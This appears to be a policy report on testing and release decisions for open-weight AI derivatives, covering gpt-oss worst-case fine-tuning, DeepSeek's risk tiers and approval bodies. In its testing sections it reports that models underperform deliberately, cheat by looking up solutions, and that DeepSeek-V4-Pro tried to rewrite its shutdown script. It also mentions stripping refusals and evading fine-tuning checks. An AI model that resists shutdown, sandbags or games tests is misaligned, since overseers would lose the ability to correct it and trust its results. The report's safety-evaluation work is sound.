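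The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3, with its refusals removed for the biology tests, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The expert scores below come partly from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document published with the model.

| Biology test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
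|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Multiple choice on hands-on knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answer) | Not above | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median) | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above |

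The released version of gpt-oss scored about 0% on the long-answer test because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored higher than the experts. Someone who read only the ordinary safety results would have missed this difference.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

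The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. On professional-level challenges, the modified model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts at a professional-level challenge to reach a 75% success rate. That many attempts would be hard to hide on a live system, but a well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make them in private.

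OpenAI concluded that the modified model was generally no better than o3, which it had already placed below "High", the level at which its policy treats a model as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm. In biology, High means giving novices real help in creating known threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss hadn't reached High in either area. Another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI concluded that the release would add only a little to what attackers had, and published the weights.

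The comparison with other open models is fairly cautious. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated them and probably exaggerated what gpt-oss would add. The argument from o3 requires more trust, because it holds only if OpenAI had classified o3 correctly and a lower score on these tests means less danger in practice, although most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for the real task. The researchers also admit that they may have missed some capability, because their training data was limited, their software tools were simple, and they hadn't tried restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

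OpenAI let outsiders examine the method. The independent evaluator METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed an early draft and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to use a browser, so a developer with much less money could probably reproduce a good part of the estimate. The result also depended on when the models were compared. SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model at the time. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while the work was still going on, and they performed roughly as well as the modified gpt-oss in OpenAI's follow-up tests. Within a few weeks, its small advance over other open-weight models in biology had shrunk to almost none.

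If each developer shows only that its model adds little risk compared with the last one, a series of small increases can still add up to a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also look at absolute risk. The acceptable level of each kind of risk is a matter for the release decision.

### Tests that overstate how long safeguards last

Some developers claim to have safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In 2024, Qi and colleagues re-examined two such methods and found that the original tests, which covered roughly one kind of attack, had overstated their durability. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, small differences in fine-tuning settings could be enough to defeat them.

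Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the later literature. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers attack the defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. These figures aren't directly comparable, because each step can use many examples. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps would be 9,600 examples, which is not obviously worse than the original papers report. Comparing durability results requires converting them to a common unit.

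Even a correct count of fine-tuning steps may be a poor measure of protection. Some models from 2025 resist thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues note that an attack on that scale may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The time, money and data an attacker would need are better measures. Researchers have also focused on fine-tuning and paid less attention to whether defences survive merging, compression or distillation, which people routinely do to open models for ordinary reasons.

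### Matching the depth of testing to the model

Few makers of derivatives could repeat OpenAI's study, and most don't need to. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what a test would reveal against the burden of running it, and starting with tests that are easy to run and would be informative if the model failed them. If a model can't answer basic multiple-choice questions about virology, for instance, the tester may be able to rule out elevated risk and stop testing. A good score justifies a harder test, though it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. If nobody has estimated the risk yet, the training data, development techniques and planned reach of the release can help testers choose which tests to run.

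A screening test can rule out a capability only if refusals don't count as wrong answers. Dombrowski's team avoided this problem in their multiple-choice test by recording the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, even when it would have refused to answer.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to open weights. They argue that existing practice suits closed models but fails to account for the particular risks of open ones, and they propose a numbered set of approaches to address those risks. Of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one fulfilled approaches one to four, and most fulfilled none. This agrees with Casper and colleagues' finding about gpt-oss, though Stephen Casper worked on both papers. A derivative's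 maker will therefore usually have no worst-case results for the base model to build on.

The natural way to decide how thoroughly to test a derivative is by what changed. A maker who has only compressed a model could rerun the refusal tests and a small set of capability tests, and stop if the results match the base model's. A maker who has trained a model on security exploits should expect to run the full worst-case test for hacking, but could probably do less testing in biology. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, is working on ways to measure how much a model's behaviour changes after modification. It intends them to help decide when a modified model counts as a new one under the EU's AI Act, but a maker could use similar measurements to decide how much more testing to do.

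The tester should also describe the imagined attacker in writing before testing, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests specifying the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without this description, a developer can test against an amateur and declare the model safe, and readers can't tell that a state laboratory was never considered.

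### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the best open and closed models affects how much a derivative could add to what attackers can already do. If open models are years behind, a clever modification might give attackers quite new abilities, but if they are a few months behind, attackers can soon get similar abilities by downloading an unmodified open model.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025.

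AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those a data analyst might manage to those for people with more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

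The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a network. The main example has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

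A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier moves quickly. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had measured. The open model GLM-5.2 came out two months later and didn't match them, though AISI says this result doesn't predict whether later open models will. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have since tested a later open model, Kimi K3, and found that it trails the leading closed US models in hacking.

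At advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave every model the same amount of text to work with. If it had given them the same amount of money instead, V4-Pro could have made about 70 attempts for each one by Opus. Where failed attempts carry no penalty, the extra attempts could shrink the gap considerably.

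SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on both hacking and biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report, SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Refusals may therefore prevent outside testers from measuring what the best closed models can do, and a derivative compared with a model that keeps refusing will look closer to the frontier than it is.

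Both groups tested base models, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. A derivative built for hacking could be closer to the frontier than either result suggests.

### How testing goes wrong

The most common danger is probably weak elicitation, when the tester fails to bring out what the model can do because prompts are poor, tools are missing or time limits are too short. Signs of it include scores that jump after a small change in the set-up or are still climbing when the test runs out of budget. Records of failed attempts can also reveal it. In the gpt-oss study, the hacking model often misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues attributed this to a lack of general skill at long tasks, but an attacker with better software might overcome some of these failures. The researchers also tried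 several other ways of raising the score, and none added more than four points. Reviewers should look for this kind of evidence, because a report that describes only one set-up doesn't show how much higher the score could go.

A model that recognises a test can also distort the results itself, by refusing more than it would with real users or by doing worse than it can. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes underperform deliberately when a prompt told them to. It reported no evidence of models doing so spontaneously, but the testing it describes runs only to 2025, and the same may not be true of newer models. A developer who wants a model to stay below a threshold could also train it to underperform. One sign of this behaviour is a much worse result on a well-known test than on fresh questions of the same difficulty. Another is a large improvement after too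 little extra training to have taught the model anything new. Where the model writes out its reasoning, remarks about being tested are a more direct clue.

Cheating inflates scores. A model may look up a published solution, for example, and so appear to have a skill it lacks. The tester will see correct answers with no work behind them, or visits to pages that contain the solution. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. OpenAI blocked pages containing solutions during the gpt-oss tests, and for one biology test it had experts write down protocols that weren't available online.

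Some makers rely on the base model's results instead of testing the derivative. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that a safety test applies only to the specific model tested. A base model can pass a test that its derivatives would fail, and with open weights nothing ensures that anyone tests the derivatives before use. Even two versions from the same developer can give different results. Wallace and colleagues tested a modified version of a nearly finished gpt-oss, which scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test of hands-on biology. OpenAI used the release version for the model card, and o3 scored higher. The difference is trivial, but a threshold set between the two scores would have given opposite answers.

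Results reused from the base model are easy to spot if the report identifies exactly which weights the tester ran. The scores will be identical to the base model's, or the tests will have been run before the derivative existed. If the report doesn't identify the weights, a reviewer should assume the results were reused.

It is sometimes reasonable to reuse the upstream developer's test results. If the developer has estimated what a well-funded attacker could make its model do, a hobbyist's small modification probably won't exceed that estimate. But the estimate becomes outdated. Someone modifying gpt-oss today can train it on answers from much stronger models than existed in August 2025, which OpenAI's tests didn't cover.

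Many downstream developers lack the means to test their models properly. OpenAI had in-house biology data, PhD scientists to set the expert scores, outside specialists and a very large computing budget. Someone who fine-tunes a hosted model may be unable to switch off the provider's filters, so they can test the model only with those filters on. With open weights, the obstacle may be hardware. Dombrowski's toolkit is free, but on a server with eight high-end Nvidia processors it can remove safeguards only from models of up to about 300 billion weights, and Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, has about a trillion.

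These limits appear as omissions in test reports. A report may be accurate but give only a refusal rate and a few public benchmark scores, with no expert baseline and no result for the model after modification. For an open-weight release, the result after modification matters most.

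## Turning test results into a release decision

Deciding whether to release a model takes a standard for what counts as safe as well as test scores. If the people who want to release the model set that standard after seeing the scores, they will be tempted to choose one the model happens to meet. Writing the standard before testing leaves them less room to do this, but they may have no established one to copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares developers and jurisdictions and finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly.

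### The parts of a decision rule

A rule needs four parts:

- a measured level, such as a score on a hacking test, with the test conditions stated
- a reference point, which may be another model's score, the performance of human experts or a description of unacceptable harm
- a margin for uncertainty
- a fixed consequence for each possible result

For a single test, the rule can be as simple as releasing the weights if s + m < r, where s is the model's score, m is the margin and r is the reference score.

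Part of the margin covers chance. If a model solves 58 of 100 tasks, the statistical uncertainty is about ten points either way. With 1,000 tasks and the same success rate, it would be about three. The margin also has to cover weak testing, which no formula can quantify. One rough guide is how far the score moved when the testers changed the prompts, tools or time limits. If a different set-up added four points, a patient attacker could probably add at least as much.

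A test result can lead to something between full release and no release. A developer might keep the model hosted, give the weights only to approved users, or publish a weaker version. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to help with cyberattacks, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. But the rule should state in advance which result leads to which consequence, or people will argue about it again once they see the scores.

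OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss had most of these parts. The measured level was the worst-case score, the main reference point was o3, and a model that stayed below High could be released. The margin is harder to find, and OpenAI needed one on the biology test where one version of gpt-oss scored above o3 and another scored below it.

### Marginal risk

The usual starting point for choosing a reference is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. They argued that showing an open model could help someone cause harm isn't enough, because a search engine could too. What matters is the marginal risk, measured against closed models, the web and other tools. They set out six steps for assessing it:

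1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For a derivative trained to write phishing emails, a reviewer would compare its emails with those that freely available models already write. The reviewer would also ask how many of the extra emails would get past spam filters.

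Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. In their own examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software flaws but considerable for fake intimate images. Their judgement about hacking is from 2024 and is too old to reuse, because models have become far better at it since. Their method has held up better, but developers still don't apply it much. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

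Marginal risk is appealing because it focuses on what the release decision can change. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one does little to stop attackers and deprives honest users of something useful. The weakness is that the result depends on what other developers, including careless ones, have released, and on whether the closed models in the comparison have their safeguards on.

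### Red lines

A red line is a level of capability or risk at which a developer commits not to release a model. It is absolute, so other models' scores don't affect it. For example, a developer might refuse to publish any model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen.

The best argument for red lines is that another developer's release of a dangerous model doesn't make a society better able to survive an epidemic. Red lines also prevent developers from justifying each release by pointing to the previous one, which matters more as the number of developers grows. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that make highly capable systems and release them with open weights.

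Deciding where to draw the line is difficult. DeepSeek, as quoted by Actualno, bases its own red lines mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion. Tests help less than one would hope, because nobody knows exactly which score on a virology test corresponds to a usable weapon. Once somebody has published a model beyond a red line, holding back every similar model also provides less protection, but still has real drawbacks.

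A sensible rule uses both the marginal comparison, which can determine how closely to examine a model, and the red line, which can determine when to stop regardless of the comparison. DeepSeek's new policy works roughly this way, with an important exception at the lowest tier.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published its 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on 3 December 2026. Chinese developers had rarely published safety results. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models (about 31) from nine leading Chinese companies.

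DeepSeek's policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself without permission, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek assigns each area its own tier, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, and doesn't use an overall ranking. Separate tiers suit derivatives, which are often excellent at one thing and mediocre at the rest.

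DeepSeek assigns the tier by comparing the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese news summary, gives the requirements roughly as follows.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | To offer a hosted service | To publish the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures | Standard procedures |
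| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce risk, and approval | The same, plus tests without outer safeguards and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis | Red-line analysis showing a sufficient safety margin, documented internally |

At DeepSeek, an internal ethics committee must approve any release of L2 or L3 weights. Permission to offer a model through the company's website or API (the connection that other programs use) doesn't authorise publishing its weights, which requires a separate decision, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

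If DeepSeek can't show the L3 margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek won't go ahead with any release whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable.

The provider's outer safeguards can make a large difference, and people who download the weights don't get them. In late November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned. In one test, according to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

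Accounts differ on when DeepSeek must run tests without these safeguards. IT之家 lists the tests as a condition for L2 weights, while TechNode describes them as a requirement for every open-weight candidate. The broader reading makes more sense, because if DeepSeek tested only L2 models this way, the safeguards could hide enough of a model's ability that it was placed in L1 and never got the test that would have moved it to a higher level.

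Even the broader version is milder than worst-case testing because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. The published accounts don't mention adversarial fine-tuning, though DeepSeek could include it when working out the safety margin.

Outsiders will find it hard to check that margin. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full margin analyses. Future model cards must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it chose to release. A careful reader could probably reconstruct the tier from those cards and public benchmark scores, but would have to trust DeepSeek on the distance from the red line.

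### Whether DeepSeek's policy covers other people's derivatives

DeepSeek's policy almost certainly doesn't cover models that other companies fine-tune from its weights. According to IT之家, the policy concerns risks from models that DeepSeek itself develops, and no duty on anyone else appears in the published accounts. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and republish them. A company that fine-tunes a DeepSeek model for hacking therefore doesn't have to follow the policy's rules on tiers, analysis or committees.

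The policy probably covers derivatives that DeepSeek makes. If DeepSeek again trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, as it did in 2025, the resulting models would presumably count as models it had developed.

The policy can help with other developers' derivatives only indirectly, by making DeepSeek more careful about the base model. Those developers could adopt the tiers voluntarily, since the tiers require only test scores and two reference models.

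### An invented derivative

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model for security work. On a hacking test, the best open model scores 52 and the best closed model scores 70 (all scores here are invented). The fine-tuned model scores 45 with the filters the company serves it with, and 58 without them. Later, another developer releases an open model that scores 65.

| What the company compares | Derivative | Best open model | Best closed model | Tier for hacking |
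|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hosted service | 45 | 52 | 70 | L1 |
| The weights | 58 | 52 | 70 | L2 |
| The same weights after the new release | 58 | 65 | 70 | L1 |

At first, the company could offer the hosted service under standard procedures. To publish the weights, it would need a red-line analysis, measures to reduce risk, a decision about staging, and approval. If it used the score of 45 for both decisions, it would skip these steps.

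When the best open score rises to 65, the weights drop to L1 and those extra requirements no longer apply, even though the derivative is as dangerous as before. The company could therefore avoid the requirements by waiting for a competitor to raise the best open score.

Before accepting the lower tier, a reviewer should check whether the gap between 58 and 65 is real. If the test has 100 tasks and the two results vary independently, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, as large as the gap. With a margin of ten points, the derivative would stay in L2, since 58 + 10 = 68, which is more than 65. It would also have been in L2 before the new release, because 68 is below 70.

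The reviewer should also compare which tasks each model solves, because an attacker can download both. If the derivative solves ten tasks that the 65-point model fails, the two together solve 75, more than the best closed model does. The derivative then adds a good deal of risk despite its lower score. It could also add risk by running on cheaper hardware, which the test doesn't measure.

### What happens when the reference point moves

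Withholding a hacking model protects few people if attackers can already download a better one, which is a fair argument for letting the tier drop. But this assumes that the better model is itself acceptable, and the rule doesn't require anyone applying it to an L1 model to check. If the 65-point model were already past a red line, the tier requirements alone would let any developer publish models scoring just below it without a red-line analysis. The only remaining barrier would be DeepSeek's general promise not to release unacceptable models, which is easy to overlook when the procedure doesn't call for the analysis.

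Small increases can also add up. If a rule lets each new model beat the best open one by up to three points, six releases could raise the best open score from 52 to 70. Each developer could still truthfully report a small marginal risk.

DeepSeek's lowest tier, L1, can't raise the reference point on its own, because L1 models by definition score below the best open model. The increase has to come from L2 and L3 releases, for which DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis, or from developers with weaker rules. Those developers are harder to deal with because a cautious company can't stop them from raising the reference point, but it can refuse to relax its own rule automatically when they do.

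The closed reference point causes a different problem. Suppose the best open score stays at 52 and the best closed score rises from 70 to 90. A derivative that scores 72 would fall from L3 to L2, even though attackers can't download anything new. If the new closed model is well guarded, most attackers can't use its hacking ability either. The best closed score is useful for spotting models with unusual abilities, but a rise in it is a poor reason to loosen the conditions for publishing weights.

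Even the wording of the reference needs care. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), one developer's policy, requires protection of unreleased weights only for models "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". Read literally, this covers nearly every model, since almost any model can match some weak open one. The drafters probably meant the strongest open model. DeepSeek's reference raises the further question of whether the strongest open model can itself be a derivative. If so, one person who uploads a dangerous fine-tune can lower the tier of other developers' models. If not, the comparison leaves out a model that attackers can download.

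A downstream developer adopting DeepSeek's tiers could fix much of this by recording the reference models and the date, and by requiring a short red-line analysis at every tier. It could also require a person to approve any drop in tier caused by someone else's release.

### The green, yellow and red zones

Concordia AI and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, published their framework for open-weight models in November 2026. It applies only to models near the frontier in some risk area. Tse and colleagues start from the level of risk and ask what kind of release is acceptable at that level.

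| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after likely modifications | Publish the weights, with documentation and ways to report problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage the release, or offer only hosted access while assessing the weights |
| Red | Past a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

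For the green zone, Tse and colleagues require acceptable risk from both the base model and what others might make from it, including versions with the refusals removed. The upstream developer therefore has to consider derivatives in its release decision, which DeepSeek's published tiers don't clearly require. Under the framework, people who adapt, host or deploy models should also set up their own internal controls, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when somebody modifies a model for harm.

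Open weights cause the most trouble in the yellow zone, because a provider's usual safeguards against moderate risk, such as identity checks and filters, don't work on someone who has the file. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend other channels, such as access for vetted researchers and auditors or downloads for approved users. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3, which it gave to vetted security partners before the weights became public.

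To place the invented derivative in a zone, a reviewer would need to know what real-world abilities a score of 58 on the hacking test represents, and how much further an attacker could push the model. The scores of 52 and 70 would help to estimate marginal risk but wouldn't define the zones. Tse and colleagues rely for those boundaries on an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets both red lines and "yellow lines", or early warnings that call for stronger measures. DeepSeek's policy also refers to that framework's red-line categories.

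DeepSeek treats loss of control as one of its four risk areas, while Tse and colleagues leave it out when they identify the risks of open release. They found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse, but they keep the earlier framework's red line for it, so a model could still fail for crossing it.

### Why thresholds are lower for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They organise the argument around where people use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm.

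Because no provider controls where and how people use open weights, more of the model's dangerous ability can turn into actual misuse. The range of possible attackers is also wider. Tse and colleagues divide them into ordinary users, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. Ordinary users can't do difficult fine-tuning themselves, but a professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Developers therefore have a strong reason to test against a well-resourced attacker, even when they worry most about amateurs.

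Tse and colleagues would judge what an open-weight model enables by its worst-case result, but would judge a hosted model as it runs, with refusals and monitoring in place. That seems too lenient for hosted models that customers can fine-tune, since Halawi's team got around OpenAI's checks on its fine-tuning service. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between open-weight and hosted models is less clear in practice.

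It gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be, and a developer could easily count the same danger twice when choosing one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer accepts scores up to 60 for a hosted model. If attackers can typically add 13 points to an open model, the limit for the model as released should be 47. A developer who has already run the worst-case test has measured those 13 points and should start from 60. The developer might still choose a lower limit, because it can't monitor how people use the weights or recall them, but it shouldn't also subtract the 13 points.

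The threshold can be higher where society is better able to cope. For example, defenders can run open models on their own machines to find and repair flaws, and DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues say that a model may therefore be acceptable in one society but not in another. The harm does vary between societies, but that is hard to take into account when deciding whether to release open weights, because anyone can download them anywhere. A developer in a well-defended country would have to consider the hospitals and power companies in poorly defended ones.

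### Meta's threat scenarios

In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta instead identifies scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe and asks how much a model would contribute to carrying them out. A model reaches the critical threshold if it would contribute substantially. If Meta can't reduce the risk, it must apply the measures set out in the framework.

In Meta's original version, from February 2025, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. That made the decision depend almost entirely on marginal risk, because a model can't uniquely enable something that an existing model already enables. Under "substantially contribute", a model could reach the threshold even when another model would help just as much. Much depends on how Meta measures the contribution. A rival's release changes nothing if testers compare people using the model with people using only a search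 engine, but it can change the baseline here too if the comparison group can use the best open model.

Meta applies the same standards to open models, controlled API access and closed models. Release depends on whether Meta can mitigate the risk, and fewer mitigations still work once people have the weights. The same standard can therefore permit a hosted service and rule out a download, provided the assessors disregard safeguards that a user could remove. A single standard isn't necessarily more lenient than the lower thresholds that Tse and colleagues want.

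In August 2026, Meta said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Under DeepSeek's tiers, such a model would face extra conditions if it matched the best open model in any risk area. Under Meta's rule, assessors would instead have to show how far the model could take someone through a particular attack. This is closer to what people fear, but it costs more to test and leaves more to judgement. A small company that modifies Muse Spark could compare benchmark scores much more easily than it could run a realistic study of an attack.

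### When to test again

A release decision applies to a particular model, in the form and at the time it was assessed. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training methods, model architecture, tools and agent abilities, or release mode. Nearly every derivative involves at least one of these changes, but the retest can often be small. The table adapts their list to derivatives and adds some events outside the developer's control.

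| What changed | What to check |
|---|---|
| New fine-tuning data | Refusals, and any risk area related to the data |
| New training method, such as reinforcement learning | Abilities in every risk area that the training could improve |
| Merging, compression or another edit to the weights | Refusals and a short set of capability tests |
| New tools or agent software | Long tasks, especially hacking |
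| A move from hosted access to open weights | Everything that relied on the provider's safeguards, plus worst-case testing |
| A stronger open or closed model | The reference scores, and whether any drop in tier is justified |
| A new way to remove safeguards or draw out abilities | The worst-case result |
| A long delay between testing and release | The reference scores and the assumptions about attackers |

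The table lists merging separately because a rule that covers only new training would not apply to it. A developer who merges models by averaging their weights can't assume that the merged model's safety results will be the average of the parent models' results.

Small changes can add up without triggering a retest if a developer compares each new version only with the one before. Five updates that each add two points to a test score may all look immaterial, but together they add ten. The developer should also compare each version with the last one that went through a full review, and set in advance the total change that will trigger another full review.

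Developers should also review the rule itself. Meta promises to review its framework at least once a year, and so does DeepSeek, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. A year is a long time when the best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Tse and colleagues suggest periodically checking whether accumulated capability gains warrant a different threshold. A developer could reasonably do this before each major release.

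For open weights, the most useful retest is the last one before publication. If a later test puts the model in the red zone, the developer can only warn users, ask hubs to remove copies and hold back the next version.

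## Who approves a release

A bad test result stops a release only if somebody has the authority to act on it. That authority could belong to the company that made the derivative, the upstream developer, an auditing firm or a government body.

| Approver | What it can see | What it can stop | What might bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own board or safety officer | Everything the developer knows about its changes, but often little about the base model | Any release, before it happens | Revenue, deadlines, loyalty to colleagues |
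| The upstream developer | Training data and use if it hosts the model, almost nothing once someone has downloaded the weights | A hosted customer's access, or a licence breach that it finds and sues over | Wanting to sell access, or to hold back a competitor |
| An independent auditor | Whatever its contract or the law lets it inspect | Usually nothing, unless a rule makes its agreement a condition | The client pays, and can hire another firm next year |
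| A public authority | Whatever the law entitles it to, and sometimes classified intelligence | Any release in its jurisdiction, if it has the legal power | Political pressure, lobbying, fear of blame |

### Approval inside the company

An approver inside the company knows the most about the model but also has the strongest incentive to release it too early. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives pushed for faster model testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. According to that report, staff had raised concerns months before a serious hacking incident involving one of the company's models.

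Large developers can separate the people who build a model from the people who approve it, as DeepSeek does with its ethics committee. In a five-person company, the approver may be the founder who promised customers the model. Such a company could give the decision to an outside director or adviser who gains nothing from the launch, and have that person write down the reasons for it before anyone announces a release date.

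According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three US agencies advised companies in October 2026 to assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and to begin only when their leadership is satisfied. The advice is voluntary and mainly for organisations running AI agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the rule would suit almost any release.

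### Approval by the upstream developer

The upstream developer can act as an approver through its licence terms. Williams and colleagues suggest that the law could require the developer to vet customers before letting them fine-tune, and to turn away anyone who has modified a model in breach of the rules. That would need a central register of offenders. The licence could list prohibited changes and state how far a customer can modify the model before using up the safety margin. It could also make the customer pay any resulting fine.

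They compare this with the EU's controls on chemicals that can be made into bombs. A supplier of ammonium nitrate must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose, ask for documents such as a licence, and report suspicious purchases. This is a reasonably good model for hosted fine-tuning, where every customer has an account and the provider can also run automatic checks. It works badly for open weights, because the supplier has no contact with most of the people who get the file, and under a permissive licence such as DeepSeek's they don't need permission.

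### Approval by an auditor

Outside reviewers usually have only an advisory role. When METR and others reviewed OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss, OpenAI acted on half of their recommendations, and the reviewers could not require it to adopt the rest.

Auditors are about to get a larger role in the United States. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to set up internal controls, have an external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. After a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January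 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

An auditor may check a company's controls without checking the model itself. A company could follow its own procedure perfectly and still release a model that most outsiders would consider too dangerous. None of the reported steps sets a level of risk at which a signatory must hold a model back. Duball notes that nobody announced a means of enforcement, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

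### Approval by a public authority

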